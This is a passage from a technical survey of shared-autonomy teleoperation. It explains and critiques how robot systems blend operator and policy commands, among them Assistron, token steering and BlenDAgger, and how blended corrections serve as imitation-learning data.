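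In a pouring task, an operator could switch between takeovers and directional advice. The operator used takeovers for roughly the first 16 episodes, when the robot was learning from scratch and needed help controlling the bottle's position and angle together, then gave advice to make small adjustments. The success rate rose from 60 percent in episode 26 to 90 percent by episode 41, but the researchers did not test whether continued takeovers would have done as well.

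## How human and policy commands are weighted

The result of a blend depends on how the software sets α, the policy's share of control. Most rules for setting α come from research on assistive robots, so the studies measure how well the person and robot perform together rather than what a policy could learn from the blended motion.

### Predicting the goal first

Dragan and Srinivasa designed policy blending for situations in which there are several objects within reach and the software has to work out which one the operator wants. It repeats three steps:

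1. Predict the goal from the operator's movements so far.
2. Compute the command that would take the robot towards that goal.
3. Set α according to how good the prediction seems, and blend the two commands.

For the first step, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, compare the operator's path with the most efficient path to each object:

score of a goal = prior probability × e^(−extra cost)

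The extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from here, minus the lowest cost of getting there from the start. Suppose two cups are equally likely at first. The operator's path has an extra cost of 0.2 if they want the left cup and 1.6 if they want the right one. The scores are then in the ratio 0.82 to 0.20, so the left cup has a probability of about 80 percent. The prediction is less reliable for operators who don't take direct paths. Some people in the pair's experiments moved along one dimension at a time, which can look like a detour.

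In the third step, assistance can be timid or aggressive. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, describe a test of both modes with eight students, who controlled a robot's arm by moving their own. In the timid mode, α rose with confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Each student had to grasp the farther of two objects. In half the trials, the experimenters gave the robot the correct goal. In the other half, the software treated the nearer object as the goal until the student's arm pose was closer to the right one.

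Timid assistance was faster when the prediction was wrong, but every student was faster with aggressive assistance when the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach. Aggressive assistance took 19.4 seconds longer on average, but only because the robot was wrong half the time by design. The group estimated that aggressive assistance would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16 percent of the time, which implies that a wrong guess lost about five times as much time as a right one saved.

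Speed did not fully explain which mode people preferred. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, the students split evenly between the two modes, and some who chose the timid one said they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion without noticing that it had taken over.

Operators can also learn to make their goals more obvious, for example by swinging wide to the left when they want the left object. After training, four people's average score for how clearly their movements showed the goal rose from 0.19 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Another four people, using a simulated robot whose arm matched a human's, improved from 0.21 to 0.42.

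### Choosing α from moment to moment

A learned policy already outputs a command, so a system can blend without predicting a goal, but it still needs a rule for setting the blending weight α. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists linear, S-shaped, hand-tuned and learned functions among those in use, and notes that a function that works for one user or task may not suit another.

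If the operator and the policy both command the gripper to move left at 6 centimetres per second, it moves left at that speed whatever α is. The rules differ only when the commands do. Suppose the policy is heading right towards the wrong cup at 6 centimetres per second. The operator pushes left at the same speed, with a joystick that can command up to 10. Simple versions of four rules would give these results:

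| Rule | α | Motion of the gripper | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: α = 0.5 | 0.5 | None | The two commands |
| Agreement: α = (1 + cos θ) / 2 | 0 | 6 cm/s left | The angle θ between the commands |
| Input size: α = 1 − input / maximum input | 0.4 | 1.2 cm/s left | The strength of the operator's push |
| Confidence: α = c, with c = 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.8 cm/s right | An estimate c of how reliable the policy is |
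| Confidence: α = c, with c = 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.6 cm/s left | The same |

**A fixed weight** can leave the robot standing still when the operator and the policy command it to move in opposite directions. To move the robot against the policy, the operator has to command a speed more than α / (1 − α) times the policy's. That means faster than the policy at α = 0.5, and more than four times as fast at α = 0.8. *SAPS* (2026), which blends teleoperation with a pretrained VLA, appears to have run into this problem. In simulation, a fixed α of 0.5 did not reduce operators' workload, probably because one task required long movements in the opposite direction to the VLA's.

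**Agreement** solves that problem by setting α from the cosine of the angle between the two commands. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, but it doesn't depend on speed. If the gripper is descending at 2 centimetres per second and the operator asks for 1, the directions match, so α is 1 and the descent doesn't slow down. If the operator's thumb slips slightly in the opposite direction, α falls to 0 and the robot almost stops. When the gripper is descending beside the cup, a push to the left is at right angles to the descent, so α is 0.5 and the rule halves both motions, as the fixed weight does.

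Weighting by **input size** leaves the policy in full control when the operator lets go of the joystick, so letting go no longer stops the robot. The drawback is that gentle corrections have little effect. Pushing the joystick halfway commands half the maximum speed and gives that command half the weight, so the operator contributes only a quarter of the maximum speed. People tend to make precise adjustments gently, so the rule gives them the least control over those adjustments.

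**Confidence** can refer to the software's prediction of the operator's goal or to the policy's choice of next action. With two possible goals, one measure of the first kind is the difference between their probabilities. Either way, the rule fails when confidence is high but the prediction or action is wrong. In the fourth row of the table, for example, the gripper keeps moving towards the wrong cup despite the operator's push.

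### Separate weights for separate axes

These rules can apply one α to the whole command or calculate a separate one for each direction of movement. If α is 0 for sideways motion and 1 for vertical motion, a push to the left moves the descending gripper left at full speed without slowing the descent. A residual correction would have the same result in this example.

Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, describe what can go wrong with a single weight. A common rule gives the robot more control as it approaches the goal:

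α = 1 − erf(remaining distance / starting distance)

Here erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. α is 0.48 halfway to the goal and 0.89 with a tenth of the distance left. Suppose the operator has moved the gripper that close to a mug and is about to rotate the gripper to grasp from the side. The robot now has 89 percent of the control over rotation too, although the operator has not begun to adjust it. People often respond to such weak control with exaggerated movements.

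Bowman and Zhang give each of the six axes of position and rotation its own weight. For each axis, the software computes α once from the robot's pose and once from the pose of the operator's hand. It then picks a value between the two based on the operator's apparent willingness to accept help, which it estimates from changes in the operator's speed. They report better agreement between operator and robot, and better task performance, than with existing methods.

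The method requires the goal pose in advance. Its estimate of the operator's willingness to accept help could also be misleading. For example, an operator who stops making adjustments near the goal can register as unwilling, when they may be satisfied with what the robot is doing.

### When two safe commands make an unsafe one

If a box stands between the gripper and the cup, the operator might steer 10 centimetres to the left of it while the policy plans to go 10 centimetres to the right. Either route is safe, but blending the two commands with α at 0.5 sends the gripper straight towards the box.

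In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) raised this objection to blending in general and argued that adjusting α does not resolve it. At α = 0.9, the gripper passes 8 centimetres to the right, but this overrides a good choice by the operator. At α = 0.1, it passes 8 centimetres to the left, but the operator is doing nearly all the steering. An attentive operator may see the collision coming and steer harder, but they are then working against the assistance.

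Trautman also proved when averaging is the right thing to do. If the policy's possible actions form a single bell curve, and the operator's intention is represented by their current command, the best compromise is a blend with

α = γ / (γ + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the policy's actions and γ sets how far the robot may depart from the operator's command. With σ² at 1 and γ at 3, for example, α is 0.75. A more certain policy has a smaller variance and gets a larger share, so this gives the confidence rule some justification.

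With routes on both sides of the box, though, the policy's actions form two peaks, and the average can fall in the gap between them. Trautman's alternative keeps both routes and reduces each one's probability according to its distance from the operator's:

new score = policy's probability × e^(−distance² / 2v)

The constant v combines γ with the variance around that route. Suppose the policy gives the right-hand route a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, and v is 100 square centimetres. The right-hand route is 20 centimetres from the operator's, so its score falls to 0.08. The left-hand route matches the operator's, so its score stays at 0.4. The robot therefore goes left, and the policy can still adjust the details of that route.

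Another objection is that some systems count the operator's input twice. They predict a goal from the operator's movements, plan towards it, and then blend the plan with the operator's command. Trautman sees no principled way to choose weights that would compensate for the double counting.

Trautman did no experiments, so the paper doesn't show how often blending causes collisions in practice. Blending also remains the best answer when the operator chooses the route that the policy ranks highest. But diffusion policies and many VLAs can represent several ways of doing a task, and the proof shows that blending is inferior in that situation.

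Oh and colleagues reshape the operator's command instead of averaging it with the policy's. The software multiplies the command by a matrix that depends on how quickly the robot's policy changes from place to place. In open space, the command passes through almost unchanged. Near an obstacle, the matrix stretches it in one direction, so the gripper tends to slide past. In a test with 16 people and a simulated arm, operators worked more efficiently than with several baselines while keeping more control. But if the operator gives no input, there is nothing to reshape and the robot stays still, so the method can't take over any part of the task.

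### Helping before the goal is clear

When a system predicts a goal and then blends, it gives little help while it is uncertain. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, observed that some actions are useful whatever the operator wants. Instead of choosing one goal, their software considers the cost of each possible action for every goal:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × cost of reaching it after that action)

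The software then moves the robot in the direction that reduces the expected cost. Planning properly for an unknown goal is too slow, so the software calculates each cost as if the true goal would become known after the next step. This simplification gives "hindsight optimization" its name.

Suppose two cups are 30 centimetres ahead of the gripper, one 10 centimetres to its left and the other 10 centimetres to its right, and the robot tries to minimise the expected remaining distance. If the cups are equally likely, moving 10 centimetres straight ahead leaves an expected 22.4 centimetres, which is better than the 23.0 left by moving 10 centimetres directly towards the left cup. A confidence rule would give no assistance here. If the left cup's probability rises to 80 percent, moving directly towards it leaves 22.2 centimetres and becomes the better move.

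Once the gripper is directly between the cups, no movement helps with both. The robot then has to wait for the operator to indicate a direction, and it assists more as its confidence grows, much as in a blend.

The software updates the probabilities using only the operator's inputs. If it also used the robot's motion as evidence, it could create a feedback loop in which the robot moves towards the left cup because that cup seems likely, and the movement makes it seem even more likely.

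In a user study, people grasped objects significantly faster and with less input using this method than using a standard system that predicted a goal and blended commands, but they tended to prefer the blending system. Many described a trade-off between speed and control, which surprised Javdani and colleagues because earlier studies had found that people usually liked the faster system. Some students in the 2013 experiment had also accepted slower assistance in exchange for more control.

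The method needs a list of possible goals and a way to compute the cost of reaching each one. If the operator wants something that isn't on the list, the robot will help with the wrong task. The method also helps only with reaching for known goals, and most household tasks involve much more.

### Treating the joystick as a measurement

A VLA does not need a list of goals, because it has learned from its training data what people do with objects. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) uses the VLA π0.5 without retraining it. The operator gives spoken instructions, and the VLA does most of the reaching and carrying. When a wrist camera shows that the gripper is close to an object and the VLA is about to open or close the gripper, the system pauses the gripper and asks the operator to help with a joystick. The operator can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

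The system treats the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the action that the operator wants, and combines it with the VLA's predictions using Bayes' rule:

p(action | joystick) ∝ p(joystick | action) × p(action)

The last term is the range of actions that are suitable according to the VLA. The term before it is high for actions close to the joystick command and falls with distance from that command, at a rate set by a variance σ².

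Assistron adjusts each of the steps by which π0.5 turns random numbers into an action chunk. Let t run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk). At each step, the software estimates what the finished action would be and adds this amount to the direction in which the numbers are changing:

adjustment = ((1 − t) / t) × (joystick command − estimated action) / (r² + σ²)

where r² = (1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²). Halfway through, the first factor is 1 and r² is 0.5. If σ² is 0.5, the adjustment equals the whole difference between the two actions. If σ² is 9.5, it is a tenth of the difference. So σ² does the job that α does in a blend, with larger values giving the policy more influence.

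If the VLA could plausibly reach for either cup, pushing the joystick left can make it generate a complete movement towards the left cup, including the rotation that the joystick didn't specify. But if every action it might generate leads to the right cup, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average again, and opposing commands can still cancel out.

Song and colleagues compared this method with linear blending and direct joystick control on one task, putting a toy grape into a drawer. Their method produced significantly shorter paths than either alternative. It was also significantly faster than direct control, but they reported no significant difference in time from linear blending. They attribute the longer paths under linear blending to cases in which the VLA chose one of several possible actions and its choice conflicted with the operator's command.

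Seventeen people who were new to the system also used it to rearrange a table in five steps, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen into a cup:

| Control | Steps completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 s |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s |
| VLA with spoken instructions only | 13.7% | Reached the seven-minute limit |

Assistron was slightly slower than the joystick and completed slightly fewer steps. People who were slow with the joystick gained the most time from Assistron. It also took less effort to use. People spoke or used the joystick for 56.5 percent of the time, or about 183 seconds, and rated the work as less mentally and physically demanding. However, they trusted the system less than direct control and were less likely to say that it did what they wanted.

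The operator cannot reliably correct the VLA when it has misinterpreted the task. The method also assumes that the operator's corrections are actions the VLA might have produced itself. When they are not, the operator's commands conflict with the VLA's, and Song and colleagues suggest that a future version detect this and switch to full teleoperation. All participants were able-bodied, although the group designed the system for people with motor impairments.

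### Writing the start of the policy's plan

Assistron needs access to the steps by which the VLA generates a motion. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) uses a different kind of access with π0-FAST, a VLA that generates each action chunk as a sequence of tokens (units from a fixed vocabulary), much as a language model generates text. Early tokens describe the broad shape of the movement, and later ones add finer detail.

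When the operator presses a key for one of six directions, the software converts a steady movement in that direction into tokens. It puts the first few at the start of the sequence, and the VLA generates the rest. Each new token depends on the earlier ones as well as the camera images, so the VLA completes a movement that begins in the direction the operator chose.

The number of inserted tokens plays a similar role to α. Chan and Kao placed four blocks around a bowl, asked the robot to pick up "the block" without specifying which, and steered it towards one of them:

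| Tokens inserted | Picked up the intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.724 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.663 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.602 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.564 |

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the gripper travelled. One token was too few to set the direction. With more than two, the policy had less opportunity to refine the motion, and the gripper tended to overshoot. When Chan and Kao inserted the two tokens later in the sequence, the robot still picked up a block, but less often the intended one.

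Steering also helped when the VLA misinterpreted an instruction. For two of four instructions, including picking up the green cube, the robot chose the wrong block every time without steering. With steering it always chose the right one, and the operator's tokens made up less than a quarter of the total. The VLA could already pick up either block, so the operator only had to direct it to the correct one.

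Seven people then used the method on two household tasks. Success at putting a toy banana into a drawer and closing it rose from 10.0 percent for the VLA alone to 72.5 percent, and the median time for successful runs fell from 74 to 42 seconds. The other task, swapping two sponges using a spare plate, requires remembering where the sponges started, which this VLA can't do. On its own it completed 16.7 percent of the steps and never finished the task, while people steering it completed 93.8 percent.

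These comparisons show how much a person can add to the VLA, but Chan and Kao did not compare their method with blending or with full teleoperation. They believe the VLA helped people close the drawer gently and that the same key presses would probably have slammed it under direct control, but they did not test this. The method works only with policies that produce tokens in sequence. These respond more slowly than policies like π0.5, so the method is less suitable for fast movements.

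## Training a policy on blended actions

The blending systems in the previous section help a person use the robot. BlenDAgger, which Smith and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in September 2026, uses blending to collect corrections for a policy that will later run alone. The operator decides when to step in, as in HG-DAgger, but the robot executes a mix of the operator's and the policy's commands, and the policy trains on that mix.

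### How BlenDAgger sets α

People rarely control all six axes at once, and most household tasks take place on flat surfaces. BlenDAgger therefore sorts the axes into three groups (horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation) and gives each group its own α. It calculates α from three quantities:

- S, the similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the operator's and the policy's commands in that group.
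- C, the confidence, depends on how familiar the scene is. The software compares the policy's internal features for the current camera images with those from its training data and measures the distance to the tenth-closest match. C is near 1 when that distance is small and near 0 when it is large.
- M, the input size, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the operator is pushing.

The rule is

α = f(S) × f(C), where f(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (w − M − 0.5)))

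The function f is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when w = M + 0.5. Because the rule multiplies the two factors, either a disagreement or an unfamiliar scene is enough to give the operator control. A hard push lowers both factors.

| Operator's push (M) | Direction compared with the policy's | Confidence (C) | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle (0.2) | Same | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Gentle (0.2) | 45 degrees apart | 0.9 | 0.46 |
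| Gentle (0.2) | At right angles | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Gentle (0.2) | Same | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Half strength (0.5) | Same | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Full strength (1) | Same | 0.9 | Almost 0 |

The rule applies only to groups the operator is moving. If the gripper is drifting right as it descends and the operator pushes left, S is −1 for horizontal movement, so the operator gets almost complete control of that group. The descent should continue as before.

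The software also smooths α by averaging each new value with the previous one. If α starts at 1 and the rule outputs 0, the smoothed value falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, which gives the operator a moment to adjust.

During interventions, α averaged 0.50 for expert operators and 0.57 for novices. Without smoothing, α can exceed 0.5 only if the two commands are less than 60 degrees apart and the operator pushes at less than half strength. So either the operators pushed gently in roughly the policy's direction much of the time, or the average includes groups they were not moving.

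The executed blend becomes the training target. If the policy is moving left at 1 centimetre per second, the operator asks for 2, and α is 0.5, the robot moves at 1.5 and the policy is trained to output 1.5.

Half of the training samples come from interventions, as Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. They drew the other half from stretches in which the policy acted alone, arguing that without these the retrained policy may change so much that it makes new mistakes. Smith and colleagues included such stretches in simulation, but these stretches lowered performance on the real robot, so for that robot they drew the other half only from the original demonstrations. Ai and colleagues had also found that training on autonomous motion greatly reduced performance in one of their simulated tasks.

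### Blending against takeover on five tasks

One task on a real robot arm was to open a cupboard, put a can inside and close the door. Another was to scoop almonds into a bag and return the scoop. The three simulated tasks were preparing coffee, putting food in a microwave to thaw, and moving an object from a counter to a cabinet. The base policies learned from 45 demonstrations per real task and 50 per simulated task.

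Two of the paper's authors, both practised operators, then gave five rounds of corrections with each method. Each round had 15 episodes on the real tasks and 10 in simulation. The baseline was HG-DAgger with the same smoothing at the start of each takeover, so a gentler start alone could not explain any difference between the methods.

| Task | Success after takeovers | Success after blending | Test runs per policy |
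|---|---|---|---|
| Almond scooping (real) | 15% | 50% | 20 |
| Cupboard stowing (real) | 40% | 70% | 20 |
| Preparing coffee | 19% | 27% | 100 |
| Microwave thawing | 5% | 12% | 100 |
| Pick and place | About 90% | About 90% | 100 |

The leads on the real tasks are large, but 20 runs is a small sample. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an example from another work in which one policy leads by 18 points after 20 runs of each, but still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse policy. If blending and takeover produced equally good policies, a gap as large as the one for almonds would appear by chance in about one in 25 comparisons, and one as large as the cupboard gap in about one in nine.

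The simulated leads are less certain despite the longer tests. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way for 100 runs when a policy succeeds half the time. The margin is smaller at low success rates, but leads of 7 and 8 points could still be due to chance. On pick and place, blending reached 85 percent success with a third fewer correction episodes before both methods levelled off.

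Blending led in every round on both real tasks and on coffee, which is more reassuring. However, the rounds are not independent, because each adds to the same pool of corrections. The two operators had also designed the method and knew when they were using it.

Smith and colleagues argue that blending itself explains the gap, because the operators intervened about equally with both methods. They test for equal intervention with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 3 means the data are three times as likely if the methods differ as if they don't. They count values above 3 as evidence of a difference, values below a third as evidence against one, and anything between as inconclusive. The factor was 0.28 for the total size of the operators' inputs, which supports their argument, but 0.57 for the number of time steps spent intervening, which is inconclusive. Neither result measures whether the corrections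 were equally skilful.

The group also looked for reasons blending might help. With blending, the executed command jumped 57 percent less at the start and end of an intervention than with takeover. Some reduction follows from the formula, since an α of 0.5 halves the jump. The corrections also followed paths 14 percent closer to the training data, as expected when part of each command comes from a policy trained on that data. Either property could make the corrections easier to learn from, but the group did not vary them separately. Li and colleagues' comparison of shared control and takeover also tended to favor shared control, but it used only ten runs per policy.

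### Corrections from novices

To see whether blending also works for beginners, Smith and colleagues ran a study with 14 people who had little or no experience controlling a robot arm. Each person worked on one of the two real tasks and used both methods. They corrected the base policy and a policy that had already received one round of expert corrections, with five runs for each combination of method and policy.

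With blending, successful runs took less time (Bayes factor 13.32) and people intervened for fewer time steps (Bayes factor 20.48). The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire gave only weak evidence of no difference (Bayes factor 0.54), so it remains unclear whether blending makes the work feel easier. There was evidence that people perceived no difference in smoothness (Bayes factor 0.26), even though the measured transitions were smoother with blending.

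The group also trained policies on the novices' corrections. Blended data improved the policy in both rounds of both tasks and did better than takeover data in all but the second round of cupboard stowing. Takeover data cut success at almond scooping to zero in both rounds.

Blending may protect the policy from poor corrections because it mixes a clumsy command with the policy's own, whereas takeover data records that command at full strength. The experiment does not test this explanation. Novice data produced smaller gains than expert data, but the experts had used a virtual-reality controller on these tasks and the novices a SpaceMouse, so skill may not be the only reason for the difference. The second round also started from a policy trained on expert corrections, so the study can't show whether several rounds of novice corrections would keep helping.

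### Which parts of the method matter

Smith and colleagues tested simpler versions of the rule on the simulated coffee task. They also tested a version of the full rule in which the robot still executed the blend but the policy trained on the human's part of it. The last column gives the median time from the start of an intervention until the robot's motion was within 20 percent of the direction and speed the operator asked for.

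| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 s |
| Full rule | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.20 s |
| Without confidence | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.28 s |
| Without similarity | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.20 s |
| Without input size | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 s |
| Confidence only | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.33 s |
| Similarity only | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.85 s |
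| Input size only | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 1.02 s |
| Fixed α of 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.15 s |
| Full rule, human labels | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.23 | – |

Every version of blending beat takeover at round 3, including a fixed α of 0.5. The group concludes that blending itself matters more for the trained policy than the particular rule. The figures support this but are too noisy to rank the rules. Success rates for the seven simpler rules range from 0.11 to 0.23, about the spread expected from 100 test runs per policy if all seven policies were equally good. With the rule that used only input size, success fell from 0.18 to 0.11 after another round of corrections.

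The rule makes a clearer difference to the operator. A gripper descending at 2 centimetres per second travels 3 millimetres before it responds to the operator with takeover, 4 millimetres with the full rule, and 23 millimetres with a fixed α. With a fixed α, the robot can't match the operator's command until the policy's command is close to it. Confidence seems to contribute most to the quick response, probably because people tend to intervene in situations unfamiliar to the policy.

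Compared with takeover, blending changes both the states the robot passes through and the labels attached to them, and the row with human labels bears on which change helps more. At round 3, success is 0.05 with takeover, 0.23 with blended motion and human labels, and 0.27 with blended motion and blended labels, which suggests that the states account for most of the gain. But at round 2 the same three figures are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.15, which suggests that the labels account for most of it. It is also unclear whether the human labels were the operators' full commands or only their weighted share of the blend, which would be a weaker motion than they asked for.

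Only takeover and the full rule have results from three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.04 at round 3. No spread is given for the other rows, so the gap between 0.23 and 0.27 could easily be chance. The repeated runs reused the same recorded corrections, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the operators collected the data again.

Takeover's success rate on the coffee task rose from 5 to 19 percent between rounds 3 and 5, while blending's stayed at 27 percent. Two more rounds might have closed the gap, so blending may mainly speed up learning on this task.

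### Learning from assisted demonstrations

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on shared control without starting from a policy's mistakes. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, people operated the robot throughout while a small network, trained by trial and error in simulation, added adjustments to their commands. The group then trained two policies to fit a gear onto a shaft, one on successful demonstrations given with the network's help and the other on an equal number given without it. The policy trained on assisted demonstrations grasped the gear in 19 of 20 trials and inserted it in 9. The policy trained on unassisted demonstrations grasped it in 6 and never inserted it. The group attributes the difference to more consistent motion in the assisted demonstrations, with fewer abrupt recoveries for the policy to imitate.

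An earlier study, *Human-Agent Joint Learning for Efficient Robot Manipulation Skill Acquisition* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2024), found that shared control sped up data collection but did not consistently improve the policies trained on the data. Ten people operated simulated robot hands with and without help from a diffusion policy. With help, they produced more successful demonstrations per hour on all three tasks, in one case 324 instead of 120. The researchers trained diffusion policies on either an expert's unaided demonstrations or a mix in which three quarters came from shared control, and the two sets of policies scored within three points of each other on every task. On a real gripper, the policies trained on mixed data succeeded in 12, 12 and 13 of 20 trials, against 11, 16 and 15 for those trained on purely human data.

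In Sha and colleagues' study, the help came from a network that had practised in simulation and received estimates of the objects' positions from a camera, so it could add skill that the operators lacked. Luo and colleagues' assistant had learned only from earlier demonstrations, and the comparison data came from an expert. In BlenDAgger, the help comes from the same policy that is making the mistakes, which makes BlenDAgger's lead over full takeover more surprising.

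A policy trained on assisted motion may also need the assistance to perform well. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019), software blocked or replaced unsafe commands while 20 people steered a simulated lunar lander. The share of safe runs rose from 38.5 to 96.0 percent. But in the hardest environment, a policy trained on those runs could not avoid the obstacles unless the safety software stayed on. Smith and colleagues tested their policies without any assistance, so their success rates already reflect any such dependence.

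### SARI: learning to help a person who stays

Someone with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm may open the same fridge every day. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, use this repetition to teach the robot to assist. (The name stands for Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction.) SARI starts with no list of goals and learns from each use:

1. One network estimates which task the person is doing from the commands they have given so far.
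2. A second network proposes the command that the person gave at similar moments in the past.
3. A third network judges whether the person's current behaviour resembles anything in the recordings, and this sets α. It learns to do so by comparing real recordings with artificially distorted copies.
4. The robot executes the blend, but the system stores only the person's commands. It retrains all three networks between uses.

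BlenDAgger trains on blended actions, whereas SARI never learns from its own assistance. Leaving the robot's commands out of the task estimate also prevents a feedback loop, which Javdani and colleagues avoided in the same way.

If the person wants something new, α should fall and return control to them. Jonnavittula and colleagues calculate that if it doesn't, the arm can stop short of the new goal. For example, the robot might know one cup while the person wants another 10 centimetres away. If α stays at 0.6 and each command is proportional to the remaining distance, the two commands cancel 6 centimetres from the new cup, and the arm settles there. The risk is greatest when the new goal is near a familiar one, because the commands for the two goals then look alike.

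In one study, ten people used a joystick to make a robot drop a lemon into a pan, pour soup and stir. With α capped at 0.6, SARI reduced the share of time they had to give input on familiar tasks, compared with both unassisted control and an earlier learning method, and nine of the ten preferred it. One disabled user also gave less input in a pilot test. These results are for a person and robot working together. SARI can return control to the person when it is unsure, which a policy trained with BlenDAgger can't do because it runs without an operator.

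As the robot improves, people who trust it may stop using the joystick. If the system stores only human commands, those runs then contain nothing to learn from. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest storing only the runs in which the person makes corrections.

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy*, also train a robot to assist someone who stays in control, and their system updates after every use. They warn that training on the raw motion can reinforce the robot's mistakes. For example, the robot may lift its arm into a shelf, and the person then has to steer it back down. The robot should learn neither movement, because the second was needed only to correct the first. The software replaces both with a straight line from where the faulty stretch began to where the person stopped correcting. BlenDAgger makes no such repair, and with α averaging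 about 0.5, the policy that needed correcting has roughly half the weight in its training targets.

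## What the learner can credit to the human

A blended action mixes the operator's instruction with the motion the operator wanted to change. Takeovers and added corrections keep the two separate, but a learner can still misinterpret them if the log is incomplete.

Suppose the policy is moving the gripper forward at 4 centimetres per second, and the operator wants it to move forward at 2 and left at 2. Written as (forward, left), the policy's command is (4, 0) and the operator's intended velocity is (2, 2).

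### One correction, recorded in different ways

| Mode | Operator's input | Executed action | What the log can show about the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | Nothing, unless the policy keeps predicting |
| Added correction | (−2, 2) | (2, 2) | It commanded (4, 0) |
| Blend with α = 0.5 | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | It commanded (4, 0) |
| The same blend, with a harder push | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | It commanded (4, 0) |

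After a takeover, the operator controls the whole motion, so (2, 2) is an obvious training target, but the log doesn't record which part of it was the correction. The operator may have only wanted the gripper to go left, and driven it slowly because remote control is difficult. A policy trained on (2, 2) would then learn to slow down unnecessarily.

An added correction gives clearer evidence that the operator meant to change the speed. To slow the gripper from 4 to 2, the operator has to push against its motion, which people are unlikely to do by accident. If the system stores a shadow prediction during a takeover, it can compute the same difference, (−2, 2), but it remains uncertain whether the operator intended the slower speed, because they didn't have to push against anything to produce it.

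The offset is correct only for the command it was added to. If retraining later changes the policy's output to (3, 1), adding the old offset gives (1, 3), which is too slow and too far left. The executed action, (2, 2), is still a valid target. Residual methods avoid this problem by freezing the base policy.

### Why operators push harder in a blend

An operator who commands (2, 2) in an equal blend gets (3, 1). If they notice that the gripper is still too fast and not moving left enough, they will push harder. To find out how much harder, set the executed action in the blending formula to the motion the operator wants, and solve for the human command:

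human command = (wanted action − α × policy command) / (1 − α)

The same formula can be written as

human command = wanted action + α / (1 − α) × (wanted action − policy command)

The second term is the compensation. When α is 0.5, the fraction α / (1 − α) is 1, so the operator has to add the whole disagreement, (−2, 2), to the motion they want, which gives a command of (0, 4). When α is 0.8, the fraction is 4 and the operator has to command (−6, 10), steering backwards to make the gripper go forward more slowly.

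The right training target depends on whether the operator compensates:

| Operator | Target if the policy trains on the executed action | Target if it trains on the operator's input |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the wanted motion, (2, 2) | (3, 1): half the error remains | (2, 2): correct |
| Compensates fully, with (0, 4) | (2, 2): correct | (0, 4): overshoots |

The following calculation, which is illustrative and not a result from a robot, shows how the two mistaken choices differ when repeated. It assumes that the operator always wants (2, 2) in this state and corrects every time, that α stays at 0.5, and that each round of training makes the policy output exactly the newest target.

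| Policy's command | Trained on executed blends, no compensation | Trained on compensated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| After round 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 4) |
| After round 2 | (2.5, 1.5) | (4, 0) |
| After round 3 | (2.25, 1.75) | (0, 4) |

In the middle column, the error halves each round. In general, it shrinks to α times its previous size, so a policy with a larger share of control learns more slowly. In the last column, the policy overshoots by as much as its original error, and the next round returns it to its starting point. Each round multiplies the error by −α / (1 − α), so the swings shrink if α is below 0.5 and grow if it is above. At the average α of 0.57 that Smith and colleagues measured for novices, the swings would grow by about a third each round.

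In practice, many methods keep old labels, and a network that averages them would reach only (2.75, 1.25) after two rounds of training on executed blends. Averaging would help with compensated inputs, because the midpoint of (0, 4) and (4, 0) is (2, 2). But a diffusion policy can represent both labels separately, so it might go left on some runs and straight ahead on others. BlenDAgger also lowers α as the operator pushes harder, so its operators need less compensation than the formula gives for a fixed α.

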